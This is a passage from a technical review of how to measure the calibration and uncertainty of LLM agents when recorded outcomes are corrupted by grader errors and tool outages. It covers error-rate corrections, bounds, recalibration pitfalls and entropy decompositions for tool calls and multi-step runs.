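$$q=\frac{s-B}{1-A-B}.$$

Lee and colleagues credit this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For the observed rate of 0.815 at a confidence of 0.9, the corrected rate is $0.765/0.85=0.90$.

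The sample has to include successful runs as well as failed ones. Suppose the evaluator draws 200 of 1,000 runs at random and tests whether each would have succeeded in a working environment. Of these, 140 would have succeeded, and the record lists 14 of them as failures, so $A=0.10$. The other 60 would have failed, and the record lists 3 of them as successes, so $B=0.05$. If the evaluator tests a run by resuming it 10 times and 7 of the continuations succeed, the run adds 0.7 to the first group and 0.3 to the second.

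The denominator of $A$ is the 140 would-be successes, not the 71 failures recorded in the sample. An evaluator who checks only failed runs would find that 14 of the 71, or about 20%, were false failures, and could easily mistake that share for $A$. Putting 0.20 in the formula would give an impossible success rate of 1.02.

The 200 checked runs give an overall success rate of 0.70 without any correction. The correction is useful for estimating the success rate at each confidence value. An agent that uses five confidence values would have only about 40 checked runs at each, while the formula uses all 1,000 runs.

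*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also considers PPI++, which instead starts from the average true outcome of the checked runs. It then adds a multiple of the difference between the recorded success rate in all runs and in the checked runs. This avoids dividing by $1-A-B$, but the checked runs must resemble the rest. Lee and colleagues show that such methods can be biased when the two sets differ, whereas the correction by $A$ and $B$ stays valid as long as the error rates are the same in both.

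The Brier score can be corrected without any binning. Because $W$, the outcome in a working environment, is always 0 or 1, $(c-W)^2$ equals $c^2+(1-2c)W$. The evaluator can replace the unknown $W$ by $(Y-B)/(1-A-B)$, which has the right average:

$$\mathrm{BS}_{\text{corrected}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[c_i^2+(1-2c_i)\,\frac{Y_i-B}{1-A-B}\Big].$$

For the calibrated agent at 0.9, this correction brings the average score from 0.158 back to 0.09. A single run can receive a negative score, so only the average is meaningful. Weather forecasters, who often score forecasts against faulty measurements, have worked on the same problem. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) credits Ferro with stating the problem precisely in 2017 and with a scoring rule that allows for errors in the observations.

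### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that $A$ and $B$ don't vary with confidence for a given true outcome. Hanada and Futami state this assumption explicitly, but agents can easily violate it. Suppose a calibrated agent states 0.9 on 100 runs and 0.5 on another 100, and the grader makes no mistakes. The 0.5 runs need more searches, so outages spoil 25% of their would-be successes, compared with 5% for the 0.9 runs. That makes 17 false failures among 140 would-be successes, or $A=0.121$. Correcting both groups with this single value gives success rates of 0.97 and 0.43, so the agent looks underconfident by 0.07 at 0.9 and overconfident by 0.07 at 0.5.

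The remedy is to estimate the error rates separately for low and high confidence, which takes more checked runs. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* points out that calculating the calibration error requires only the average noise within each bin, which is much easier to estimate than the error in each individual run.

The rates must also come from the agent and environment under test. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) had three language models judge patches by 35 coding agents for 250 software problems, and compared their verdicts with test results. On the same problems, the judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. An evaluator who measures $B=0.05$ on a weak agent and applies it to a strong one with $B=0.28$ would estimate a success rate of 0.78 when the true rate is 0.70,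 and so miss some of the agent's overconfidence.

Error rates can also drift over time. Anthropic has noticed, without measuring the effect formally, that pass rates change with the time of day, probably because traffic affects how quickly its models respond. A value of $A$ measured at night may be too low for afternoon runs.

Overestimating $A$ by 0.01 raises the corrected rate $q$ by about $0.01\,q/(1-A-B)$, and overestimating $B$ by 0.01 lowers it by about $0.01\,(1-q)/(1-A-B)$. At $q=0.9$, an error of 0.04 in $A$ shifts $q$ by about 0.04, while the same error in $B$ shifts it by only about 0.005. At low success rates, errors in $B$ matter more.

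Lee and colleagues combine these effects with the ordinary sampling error. With $n$ runs at the given confidence, $m_1$ checked would-be successes and $m_0$ checked would-be failures, the variance is approximately

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat q)=\frac{\dfrac{s(1-s)}{n}+(1-q)^2\,\dfrac{B(1-B)}{m_0}+q^2\,\dfrac{A(1-A)}{m_1}}{(1-A-B)^2}.$$

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 runs have a confidence of 0.9, and 163 of those 200 succeed. The uncorrected rate is 0.815, with a 95% interval of about ±0.05. With $m_1=140$ and $m_0=60$, the corrected rate is 0.90 ± 0.08. Uncertainty about $A$ contributes 41% of the variance, even though the evaluator has checked 200 runs. Lee and colleagues calculate that if a judge has error rates of 30% and 10% and accepts 30% of the answers, an interval shorter than 0.1 requires about 200 human labels, no matter how many answers the judge grades.

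The denominator makes things worse as the record gets noisier. When $A+B$ approaches 1, the observed rate hardly depends on the true one, and the correction magnifies every error. Several published attempts have broken down for lack of checked cases:

- *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three checked examples of one class in a film data set, and three of its four corrected rates there were below zero.
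- In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that carry out transactions for customers, an automated judge reported no defects in a batch where people confirmed 23. The corrected number of defects was zero or less, because the formula has nothing to scale up.
- *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the difference between two test conditions from 0.113 to 0.032. With 48 checked cases per condition, the interval included zero, so even the direction was uncertain.

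A corrected rate below 0 or above 1 shows that the assumed error rates don't fit the data, or that there are too few runs. Some researchers cut such values off at 0 or 1. Readers then can't tell a sound estimate of 0 from a failed one, so the report should include the value before it was cut off.

One can sometimes estimate $A$ and $B$ without knowing any true outcomes. Hanada and Futami show that three graders are enough if they err independently, because the pattern of their agreements determines each one's error rates. Two graders are enough if the runs also form two groups with different success rates. In simulations with three graders, calibration errors computed with the estimated rates were almost as accurate as those computed with the true rates.

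The approach has two drawbacks for agents. Language models that act as graders often make the same mistakes, which violates independence. All the graders of a run also see the same final state, so their agreement can't reveal false failures that tools caused. If an outage left the passenger without a flight, three perfect graders would all agree that the run failed. The method can therefore estimate only the grader's share of $A$ and $B$.

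### Bounds when the causes are unknown

If the causes of the twelve failures with a tool error are unknown, the success rate lies between 0.70 (counting all twelve as failures) and 0.82 (counting them all as successes). At a confidence of 0.7, the gap is therefore between 0 and +0.12, provided the other 88 outcomes are labeled correctly. The agent may be calibrated or underconfident, but it wasn't overconfident on these runs.

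Sampling error widens the range from 0.70 to 0.82 to about 0.61 to 0.90, using a 95% interval around each end. More runs would reduce the sampling error, but the original range narrows only when someone finds out what the unassigned runs would have done. Each resolved run narrows it by 0.01.

The ECE can be bounded in the same way. Suppose the agent also states 0.9 on 100 runs, of which 75 succeed and 5 are unknown. The absolute gap is then between 0.10 and 0.15 at 0.9, and between 0 and 0.12 at 0.7. Averaging the lower bounds gives an ECE of 0.05, and averaging the upper bounds gives 0.135. Reporting a single ECE for runs with unknown causes would hide this range.

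Ranges like these can show whether a published finding holds despite errors in the recorded outcomes. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. After each attempt, a second agent built on the same model read the proposed patch and estimated the probability that it was correct. The estimates were far above the recorded success rates. But OpenAI judged about 30% of the tasks in that benchmark to be broken. Engineers who reviewed the tasks put the share at 34%, and an automated pipeline put it at 27%.

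The worst case for the finding is that every broken task produced a false failure. Adding the whole broken share to the recorded success rate gives an upper bound:

| Model | Average estimate | Recorded success | Upper bound, 30% broken | Upper bound, 34% broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

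After allowing for broken tasks, Gemini is still overconfident by a wide margin and GPT by a few points. Claude's overconfidence disappears if the engineers' figure is right. With only 100 tasks, the share of broken ones in the sample could differ from these figures by several points.

The worst case is very unlikely, though, because Claude would have to solve all 30 broken tasks but only 27 of the 70 sound ones. Its true success rate would then be about 0.39, well below its estimate of 0.61, assuming the rate on the sound tasks also applies to the broken ones. The share of impossible tasks may also be smaller. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, reports an independent audit that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

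Some broken tasks have the opposite effect because their tests are weak and let incomplete fixes pass. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, OpenAI's reviewers most often chose weak tests as the main problem, compared with 4.1% for the automated pipeline. If any recorded successes are false for this reason, the agents were even more overconfident than the record shows. The bounds support the general conclusion of Kaddour and colleagues, but not the exact size of each gap.

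It can also be unclear whether an unfinished run should count as a failure. Lin and colleagues counted 12 of their 300 question-answering runs as failures because the agent never gave an answer, and they mention this as a possible source of label noise. Their recorded success rate was 0.657, and counting all 12 as successes would raise it to 0.697. That four-point range is small compared with the overconfidence found in most studies of agents. If the six-step limit is part of the task specification, the 12 runs are failures and no range is needed.

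### Recalibrating against a faulty record

After measuring the gap, operators often fit a rule that converts the agent's stated confidence into the success rate observed at that confidence. If the record contains errors, the rule reproduces them. An agent that states 0.9 and is right 90% of the time would have its confidence lowered to 0.815. The lower figure is correct for as-deployed success as long as the faults stay the same, but wrong for working-environment success. Once somebody repairs the service, it is wrong for as-deployed success too.

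Hanada and Futami measured this harm by training classifiers on four data sets about people, such as income and credit records, and then recalibrating them on labels that simulated annotators had partly flipped. Replacing each score with the success rate in its bin raised the true calibration error in three of the four data sets, in one case from 0.064 to 0.114. After correction for the estimated label error rates, the same method lowered the error in all four, including from 0.064 to 0.008 in that data set. Temperature scaling, which adjusts all scores with a single number, still increased the error in one data set after the correction.

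Their test on photographs used labels that contained real human mistakes, which the researchers reduced to animal or vehicle. Recalibrating to the average of the human labels cut the calibration error measured against those labels from 0.028 to 0.005, but raised the error measured against the more reliable reference labels. Recalibrating with the correction raised the error against the human labels to 0.043 but lowered it against the reference labels. An evaluator who had only the human labels would have chosen the uncorrected version, even though it was worse calibrated against the reference labels.

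A very low calibration error after recalibration therefore shows only that the estimates fit the recorded outcomes. Kaddour and colleagues reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's ECE from 0.42 to 0.01 by fitting a curve from its estimates to those outcomes. The recalibrated estimates closely match the grader's verdicts, but many of the benchmark's tasks are broken, so some of those verdicts are wrong.

*LWCal* (2026) also finds that standard recalibration methods can be unreliable when labels are corrupted. Its own method gives less weight to examples whose label contradicts the classifier's score. This is risky for agents, because overconfident agents also produce confident failures. Giving these runs less weight without checking whether they were mislabeled would make an overconfident agent look better calibrated than it is.

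*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) recommends a test that takes less work. The evaluator independently relabels a sample, removes the cases where the two labels disagree, and checks whether the calibration error changes. The paper's own conclusion held after removing 37 such cases. If the error changes a lot, the paper recommends fitting to the cleaner subset. But labels tend to disagree most on hard cases, so the cleaner subset is probably easier and has the same bias as dropping fault-hit runs. The test is useful for detecting a problem, and the relabeled sample can then supply $A$ and $B$ for the correction.

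### Figures to publish

A reader can judge a calibration result only if the report gives the counts behind it for each confidence level. For example, the rebooking agent had 100 runs at 0.7, and twelve of them failed with a tool error. The evaluator found that eight of these failures were the agent's fault and four were due to outages. The evaluator could resume two of the four outage runs, ten times each, and one succeeded once and the other four times. The other two outage runs couldn't be rebuilt.

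| Figure | Example |
|---|---|
| Runs at this confidence | 100 |
| As-deployed success and gap | 0.70, gap 0 |
| Working-environment success and gap | 0.705 to 0.725, gap +0.005 to +0.025 |
| Runs that hit an outage | 10, of which 6 succeeded and 4 failed |
| Runs with an error the agent provoked | 8, all failed |
| Treatment of fault-hit runs | 8 counted as failures, 6 kept as successes, 2 resumed, 2 unknown, none dropped |
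| Check on recorded successes | 20 of 70 tested, none false |

The range for working-environment success starts from the 70 recorded successes plus 0.5 for the two resumed runs, and its width comes from the two unknown runs. Its lower end depends on the last row. Even if none of 20 tested successes is false, up to eight of the 70 could still be false at the usual 95% confidence level, which would reduce the lower end to about 0.63.

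If the evaluator used the correction formula, the report should also give $A$ and $B$ separately, with the number and dates of the checked runs behind each. A single net error rate isn't enough, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, so 24 wrong verdicts changed the overall rate by only 0.04. The net figure was adequate for the average but was a poor measure of how reliable each verdict was.

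Confidence intervals should include the uncertainty in the error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated both rates from 164 checked pairs of review comments and applied them to 65,704 pairs. To get an interval, it resampled the 82 papers in its study 10,000 times, drew new values for both rates each time and recalculated the corrected figure. Agent evaluators can do the same with tasks in place of papers, keeping all runs of a task together. If the agent states a confidence at several points in a run, those points share one outcome, so Lin and colleagues advise resampling whole runs.

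The report should also include confidence levels with few runs. Lin and colleagues found their largest gaps in groups too small for a reliable ECE, and they recommend publishing such groups with their signed gaps and counts instead of omitting them. Comparisons between agents should list the resource and time limits alongside the results. Anthropic advises scepticism about differences of less than 3 percentage points on coding benchmarks unless both agents ran under the same documented configuration.

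## Splitting uncertainty within a single tool call

Corrected success rates describe many runs, but an operator deciding whether one booking should go ahead needs an estimate for that run, ideally one that shows how much of the uncertainty comes from the tool. The simplest case is a single call, in which the rebooking agent queries the availability service to check whether a flight has a free seat and then answers the passenger.

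### The entropy of one answer

Entropy measures how spread out the possible answers are. If the answer is yes with probability $p$, its entropy in bits is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

This is 0 when the answer is certain and 1 when yes and no are equally likely. The standard entropy formula, which *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) credits to Depeweg and colleagues, splits the total into the candidate models' average entropy and their disagreement. The disagreement is measured by the mutual information $I$, which is how much the answer reveals about which model gave it. With a finite set of models, the expectations become plain averages, as *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) notes.

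Suppose the service returns yes with probability 0.8 each time the agent sends the same call, even though the available seats haven't changed. One model repeats whatever the service returned, and another always answers yes.

| | Probability of yes | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Model that repeats the tool | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Model that always answers yes | 1.0 | 0 |
| Average of the two entropies | | 0.36 |
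| Both models pooled | 0.9 | 0.47 |

Of the 0.47 bits of total uncertainty, 0.36 comes from tool noise that reaches the answer through the repeating model, and 0.11 comes from disagreement between the models.

For a single fixed model, as Lin and colleagues observed, the disagreement term is zero and the formula counts all the entropy as noise. For the repeating model alone, the formula gives 0.72 bits of noise and no ignorance. For the always-yes model alone, both terms are zero, even though it predicts yes regardless of the service and will be wrong about every full flight.

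The split also depends on which candidates the evaluator includes and how much weight each gets, even when the tool and the repeating model stay the same. If the always-yes model has a weight of only 10%, the disagreement term falls from 0.11 to 0.03 bits. If the evaluator replaces it with a model that always answers no, at equal weight, the term rises to 0.61 bits. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, question whether the two terms of the split are appropriate measures and whether the total should split into a sum.

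### After the tool has replied

The figures above apply before the call, but the agent answers after the service has returned a result. If the result is yes, both models answer yes and the entropy is 0. If it is no, the repeating model answers no and the other answers yes, so the pooled entropy is 1 bit, all of it from disagreement between the models.

The entropy contains no tool noise in either case, because each model now puts all its probability on one answer, even though the service might return the opposite result a minute later. Anyone who samples only the agent's final answers, after the tool has replied, will therefore miss the tool noise and has to add it separately.

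### A formula for the tool call

Lymperopoulos and Sarathy (2025), in *Tools in the Loop*, work out how to add it. They describe the process with a joint distribution over the tool call $a$, the tool's result $z$ and the final answer $y$, given the request $x$:

$$p(y,z,a\mid x)=p(y\mid z,x)\;p(z\mid a)\;p(a\mid x).$$

This is the trajectory formula for one turn, with a single call and reply. It assumes that the answer depends on the call only through the tool's result and that the tool's own entropy $H(z\mid a)$ is known.

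The entropy of the answer equals the entropy of the whole chain, minus whatever remains unknown about the call and the result once one has seen the answer. Expanding both parts gives five terms:

$$H(y\mid x)=H(y\mid z,x)+H(z\mid a)+H(a\mid x)-H(z\mid x,y,a)-H(a\mid x,y).$$

The three positive terms are the uncertainty of the answer once the result is known, the uncertainty of the tool, and the uncertainty about which call the agent will make. The two negative terms remove uncertainty that never reached the answer. (Lymperopoulos and Sarathy shorten the first of them to $H(z\mid y,a)$.)

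The negative terms are hard to compute, because they require a sum over every call the model could have written. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy drop them by adding two conditions. The result must be easy to infer from the answer, which makes $H(z\mid x,y,a)$ close to zero. The request must also contain everything needed to make the call, so that seeing the answer hardly helps to guess it, and $H(a\mid x)$ and $H(a\mid x,y)$ cancel. What remains is the sum of answer entropy and tool entropy:

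$$H(y\mid x)\approx H(y\mid z,x)+H(z\mid a).$$

They call this the strong tool approximation. It suits questions that the model can't answer without the tool but can easily answer with it. For the answer entropy, they prefer semantic entropy, which first groups sampled answers by meaning, so that "yes" and "there is a free seat" count as the same answer.

Three small cases show when the approximation holds. The first two use the unreliable service from the example. In the third, the service is reliable, but the passenger has asked for a seat "to London". Half the time the agent searches Heathrow and finds a seat, and the other half it searches Gatwick and finds none.

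| Case (all figures in bits) | Answer given result | Tool | Call | Subtracted | Exact total | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model repeats an unreliable tool | 0 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Model ignores an unreliable tool | 0 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Model guesses the airport, tool is reliable | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The approximation is exact when the model follows its tool, but it includes noise that never affects the answer when the model ignores the tool. The most serious failure is the London case, where the score is 0 even though the passenger's answer depends on a coin toss.

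The first assumption can fail too. An agent normally sees its own call in the conversation. If the service returns only "2 seats", the answer will name the airport the agent searched, so it depends directly on the call.

### Three experiments

Lymperopoulos and Sarathy tested whether the combined entropy predicts which answers are correct. For one task, they generated measurements of iris flowers from a standard data set, and GPT-4o turned each set into a short question, such as which of two collectors would want the flower. The question gave the measurements but not the species, so the model had to call a classifier. Another task gave medical measurements and asked which treatment a patient should get, which depended on whether the patient had diabetes. Each task had 150 questions, and they used 30 of these to fit estimates of the hard terms in the full formula.

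The classifier was a lookup table with added noise. On half the questions it picked a class at random, and on the other half it gave the correct class a high probability. Its entropy was therefore known exactly and reliably indicated when it was picking at random.

The retrieval task used a search step instead of a tool call. The search scored Wikipedia passages by their similarity to a yes-or-no question, turned the top five scores into probabilities and drew one passage. The tool entropy was the entropy of those five probabilities. The collection contained the right passage for only half the questions.

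The table gives the AUROC for telling correct answers from wrong ones, using semantic entropy for the answer.

| Task | Model | Combined | Tool entropy alone | Answer entropy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | Llama-3-8B | 0.845 | 0.806 | 0.615 |
| Flowers | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.752 | 0.692 | 0.642 |
| Flowers | Mistral-7B | 0.786 | 0.753 | 0.667 |
| Diabetes | Llama-3-8B | 0.791 | 0.642 | 0.663 |
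| Diabetes | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.675 | 0.664 | 0.515 |
| Diabetes | Mistral-7B | 0.782 | 0.781 | 0.516 |
| Retrieval | Llama-3-8B | 0.648 | 0.629 | 0.570 |
| Retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.675 | 0.635 | 0.662 |
| Retrieval | Mistral-7B | 0.668 | 0.667 | 0.502 |

The combined score was the best of the three in every row, but most of its strength came from the tool entropy. Adding answer entropy improved on tool entropy alone by more than 0.06 only for Llama-3-8B on the diabetes task. With 120 test questions, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.04. The difference between two scores on the same questions has a smaller standard error, but the paper gives no confidence intervals, and the smaller gains could be due to chance. The short conference version of *Tools in the Loop* leaves out the column for tool entropy alone, so its readers see 0.845 for the combined score against 0.615 for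 answer entropy and may credit the combination with a gain that came mostly from the tool.

Tool entropy does so well on the flower task because of how the task is designed. The classifier guesses at random among three classes half the time, and two-thirds of those guesses are wrong, so a model that always follows it is wrong on about a third of the questions. If the classifier is always right when it isn't guessing, its entropy alone gives such a model an AUROC of 0.875. No score could do better, because nothing distinguishes a lucky guess from an unlucky one.

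The full five-term formula did worse than the approximation in almost every comparison on the flower and diabetes tasks. It reached 0.766 for Llama-3-8B on the flower task. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy attribute the worse results to the small networks that estimate the negative terms, which they trained on only 30 questions.

Gains were smaller in the retrieval task, and for Mistral-7B the entropy of the final answer's wording alone performed best, at 0.711. The approximation's conditions held less well because the models could answer some questions from memory and often had to reason further from a retrieved passage. The entropy of a search step is also ambiguous, since five passages that all contain the answer can have the same spread of scores as five irrelevant ones.

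### What the experiments leave open

The entropy of a real service's results is rarely known. The availability service returns a list of seats without a probability, so the evaluator has to estimate the entropy by repeating the same call in the same state. If 16 of 20 calls return yes, the estimate is 0.72 bits. If the service is down for an hour, or holds an outdated copy of the seat data, all 20 results may be the same, which gives an estimate of 0.

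Entropy measures the spread of the results, not their accuracy. If a service answers yes 80% of the time when asked whether a flight has seats, the entropy is 0.72 bits whether the flight has seats and the service is usually right, or the flight is full and the service is usually wrong. A service that returns the same false empty list on every call has an entropy of 0. An agent that trusts this list also has an answer entropy of 0, so the run gets the lowest possible score, which should indicate the safest runs. This could hardly happen in the experiments, because the simulated classifier favoured the correct class whenever it wasn't guessing.

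The models were also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy expect the results to carry over to larger models but didn't test this. The approximation's conditions would hold less well for a model that overrides its tool more often.

More importantly for a calibration study, AUROC only measures whether uncertain answers are wrong more often than certain ones, so doubling every entropy would leave it unchanged. Converting an entropy of, say, 0.72 bits into a probability of success requires a curve fitted to past runs. The combined score should also be compared with as-deployed success, because a wrong tool result counts as a wrong answer. Estimating working-environment success requires leaving out the tool's entropy, since a model that accurately repeats a faulty service's result would have been right with a working service.

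### Uncertainty about the call itself

The approximation leaves out the uncertainty about which call to make. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) measured how well one can detect wrong calls before running them. They gave eight models, each with at most 12 billion parameters, a request and a set of function descriptions, then compared the structure of each call with a reference. This grading doesn't use any tool's reply, so tool noise can't affect the results.

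The best score was also among those needing the least compute. It is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of all the tokens in a single call, generated by choosing the most probable token at each step. Its average AUROC over all the solvable requests combined was 0.76, compared with 0.72 for semantic entropy from ten sampled calls. It reached 0.78 when the set also included requests that none of the available functions could solve, where the right response is to make no call. Ye and colleagues also tried counting only the tokens that affect the meaning of the call. This hardly changed the AUROC but improved calibration, so AUROC and calibration need separate tests.

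*Proxy Confidence* (2026) describes using a second model, whose probabilities are available, to score the agent's call when the agent's provider doesn't expose these log-probabilities. The second model reads only the conversation, the tool's description and the call, and it scores the call while the tool is still running. The score therefore doesn't depend on the service's reply, and a time-out on that call can't lower it. However, the score reflects the second model's probabilities, not the agent's.

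### Disagreement among several models

Every term in the tool-call formula uses the same fixed model, so the formula, like repeated runs, misses the model's consistent mistakes. Estimating the epistemic part requires other plausible models. Researchers can't sample alternative versions of a commercial language model, so they use substitutes.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare a model's answers with those of models from other developers. They define three quantities, using a similarity between 0 and 1 for each pair of answers:

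- Aleatoric uncertainty is 1 minus the average similarity among the model's own answers.
- Total uncertainty is 1 minus the average similarity between its answers and those of the other models.
- Epistemic uncertainty is the total minus the aleatoric part.

The experiments used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, including question answering, translation and summarization. Two answers from each of the five models predicted errors better than ten answers from one model. The AUROC rose by 0.15 on questions that combine facts from several documents and by 0.13 on translation from German. With larger models on short factual questions, it rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epistemic uncertainty was most useful on confident errors. Among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent, wrong answers had clearly higher epistemic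 uncertainty than correct ones.

The method worked worst on summarization, where good answers can differ widely and disagreement doesn't mean that any answer is wrong. It also fails when the models share a mistake. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. An exploratory comparison found that smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong options more often than chance would predict. Slightly altered copies of one model are even less independent. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that such copies can stay close to the original where it is wrong.

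None of these tasks involved an unreliable tool, and tool noise distorts the method in several ways. Suppose five identical copies of the repeating model each call the availability service once. They will give different answers about two times in three. Several calls per copy would show that the answers vary just as much within each copy as between copies. But if one model runs during an outage and another runs after it, even many calls per model won't distinguish the effect of the outage from a real disagreement.

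Tool noise can also push the estimate below zero. In the two-model example, let the similarity be 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise. Two answers from the repeating model match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, but each matches the always-yes model's answer with probability 0.80. The repeating model's epistemic uncertainty is then 0.68 − 0.80 = −0.12, because noise makes it agree with itself less than with the other model. The evaluator can avoid this by replaying the same recorded result to every model. Each model then answers consistently, and the estimate for both is 1 after a recorded no, when they always disagree, and 0 after a recorded yes, when they always agree. If the recorded result is false, however, all the models may accept it, and their agreement again does not indicate whether the answer is right.

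### Disagreement among clarified requests

Changing the input is easier than finding more models. One can vary the worked examples in the prompt and treat each version as a different model. But *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) points out that disagreement among the resulting responses also depends on settings like the temperature, so it doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty cleanly.

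Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, vary the request instead. A language model writes several clarified versions $C$ of it, such as "a seat to London Heathrow" and "a seat to London Gatwick". The model under test answers each version several times, and the entropy of the pooled answers splits as

$$H\big(q(y\mid x)\big)=\underbrace{I(y;C\mid x)}_{\text{ambiguity}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_C\big[H(q(y\mid x,C))\big]}_{\text{what remains}}.$$

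The formula has the same form as the one for several models, but the two terms swap roles. Disagreement now measures the aleatoric uncertainty that comes from the ambiguity of the request. The entropy that remains after clarification estimates epistemic uncertainty, provided that ambiguity is the only source of randomness.

Hou and colleagues tested the ambiguity term with GPT-3.5 on questions that people had labelled as ambiguous or clear. The term detected ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.72 when GPT-4 wrote the clarifications and 0.90 when they came from the data set. Varying the worked examples instead gave 0.54, barely better than chance. These results support only the ambiguity term, which is the paper's focus. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that treating the remainder as epistemic departs from the usual definition.

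The method requires ambiguity to be the only source of chance, and an unreliable tool adds another. In the London case with a reliable service, the method correctly gives 1 bit of ambiguity and 0 bits of ignorance. Now suppose the service returns the correct result only 80% of the time for either airport. The pooled answers are still half yes and half no, so the total is still 1 bit. But each clarified request now has an entropy of 0.72 bits, so the method gives 0.72 bits of ignorance and only 0.28 of ambiguity, even though the model has no gap in its knowledge and the request is as ambiguous as before.

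Both methods therefore misplace tool noise. With enough calls, comparing models counts it as aleatoric, while clarification counts it as epistemic. With only one call per clarified request, a random difference between two results can also be mistaken for ambiguity.

Neither method detects a false belief that doesn't depend on the wording. The model that wrongly thinks every discount ticket can move to a partner airline gives the same answer to every clarified version, so the remainder is 0. If the other models share this belief, comparing them won't reveal it either.

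### Measuring the three parts separately

The evaluator can keep tool noise out of the other estimates by fixing one part of the process at a time:

1. Save the conversation before the call and let the agent write the call several times for each clarified version of the request. Differences between versions point to an ambiguous request. Differences within one version come from the model.
2. Choose one call and send it repeatedly to estimate the tool's entropy, restoring the database each time if the call changes data.
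3. Give each distinct result to several models, with the same conversation, and compare their answers.

In the yes-or-no example, repeating the call gives a tool entropy of 0.72 bits. When both models receive the recorded results, their disagreement is 1 bit after a no and 0 after a yes, or 0.20 bits on average. The sum is 0.92 bits, about twice the 0.47 bits of the pooled answer, because one model answers yes whatever the service returns. The evaluator should therefore report the parts separately, not as shares of a total.

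Steps 2 and 3 take 20 tool calls and 30 model answers for one decision, if the calls return two distinct results and three models each answer five times per result. This is feasible for a sample of runs, but too slow for every booking. A live system would need a faster method, such as asking the agent for separate confidences in the tool and in its own judgement, and would have to handle runs with more than one call.

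## Following uncertainty along a multi-step run

A rebooking run contains several tool calls, passenger replies and model choices. To measure how much of the run's uncertainty comes from the environment, an evaluator has to combine what happens at each step.

### Action terms and observation terms

Let $a_t$ be the agent's action at step $t$, $o_t$ the observation that follows, and $h_{t-1}$ the history the agent can see before it acts, starting with the task $s_0$. The chain rule for entropy, in the form that Lin and colleagues use, turns the entropy of a run of $T$ steps into a sum:

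$$H(\text{run}\mid s_0)=\underbrace{\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(a_t\mid h_{t-1})}_{\text{action terms}}+\underbrace{\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(o_t\mid h_{t-1},a_t)}_{\text{observation terms}}.$$

The action terms measure how unpredictable the model's choices are, and the observation terms measure how unpredictable the replies of tools and users are. Lin and colleagues warn against dropping the observation terms. The sum of the action terms alone is not the entropy of the actions, because the action terms are conditioned on histories that contain observations.

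It is tempting to read the observation terms as environment noise. But an agent searches for seats because it doesn't know which ones are free, so even a perfect service gives replies that the agent can't predict. Let $S_t$ be the true state of the environment, which here means the seats that are actually free. The observation term then splits into two parts:

$$H(o_t\mid h_{t-1},a_t)=\underbrace{I(o_t;S_t\mid h_{t-1},a_t)}_{\text{information}}+\underbrace{H(o_t\mid S_t,h_{t-1},a_t)}_{\text{noise}}.$$

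Suppose the agent asks whether an afternoon flight has a free seat, and before getting the answer it considers yes and no equally likely. All figures in the table are in bits.

| Service | Entropy of the reply | Noise | Information about the seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right 90% of the time | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Answers at random | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The observation term is 1 bit for both a perfect service and a random one. The evaluator can tell them apart by repeating the same call in the same state, with no seat sold in between. The perfect service gives the same answer every time, while the random one's answers split evenly. The spread of the repeated replies estimates the noise, and the rest of the observation term is information about the state.

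The test also works for the simulated passenger if the evaluator groups her replies by meaning. If asked five times whether she must arrive tonight, she may word her answer differently each time but mean the same thing. As with a single call, the test misses a lasting outage, because the outage has in effect become part of the state and the reply gives information about the service instead of the seats.

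The trajectory formula from Oh and colleagues looks almost identical, but it puts the agent's uncertainty about the database in the first term of the sum, the uncertainty about the task. Their state $E_i$ includes the database, so the uncertainty of an observation given the state is noise alone. If the observation term is estimated from the visible conversation, without the database, the estimate includes both noise and the agent's uncertainty about the database.

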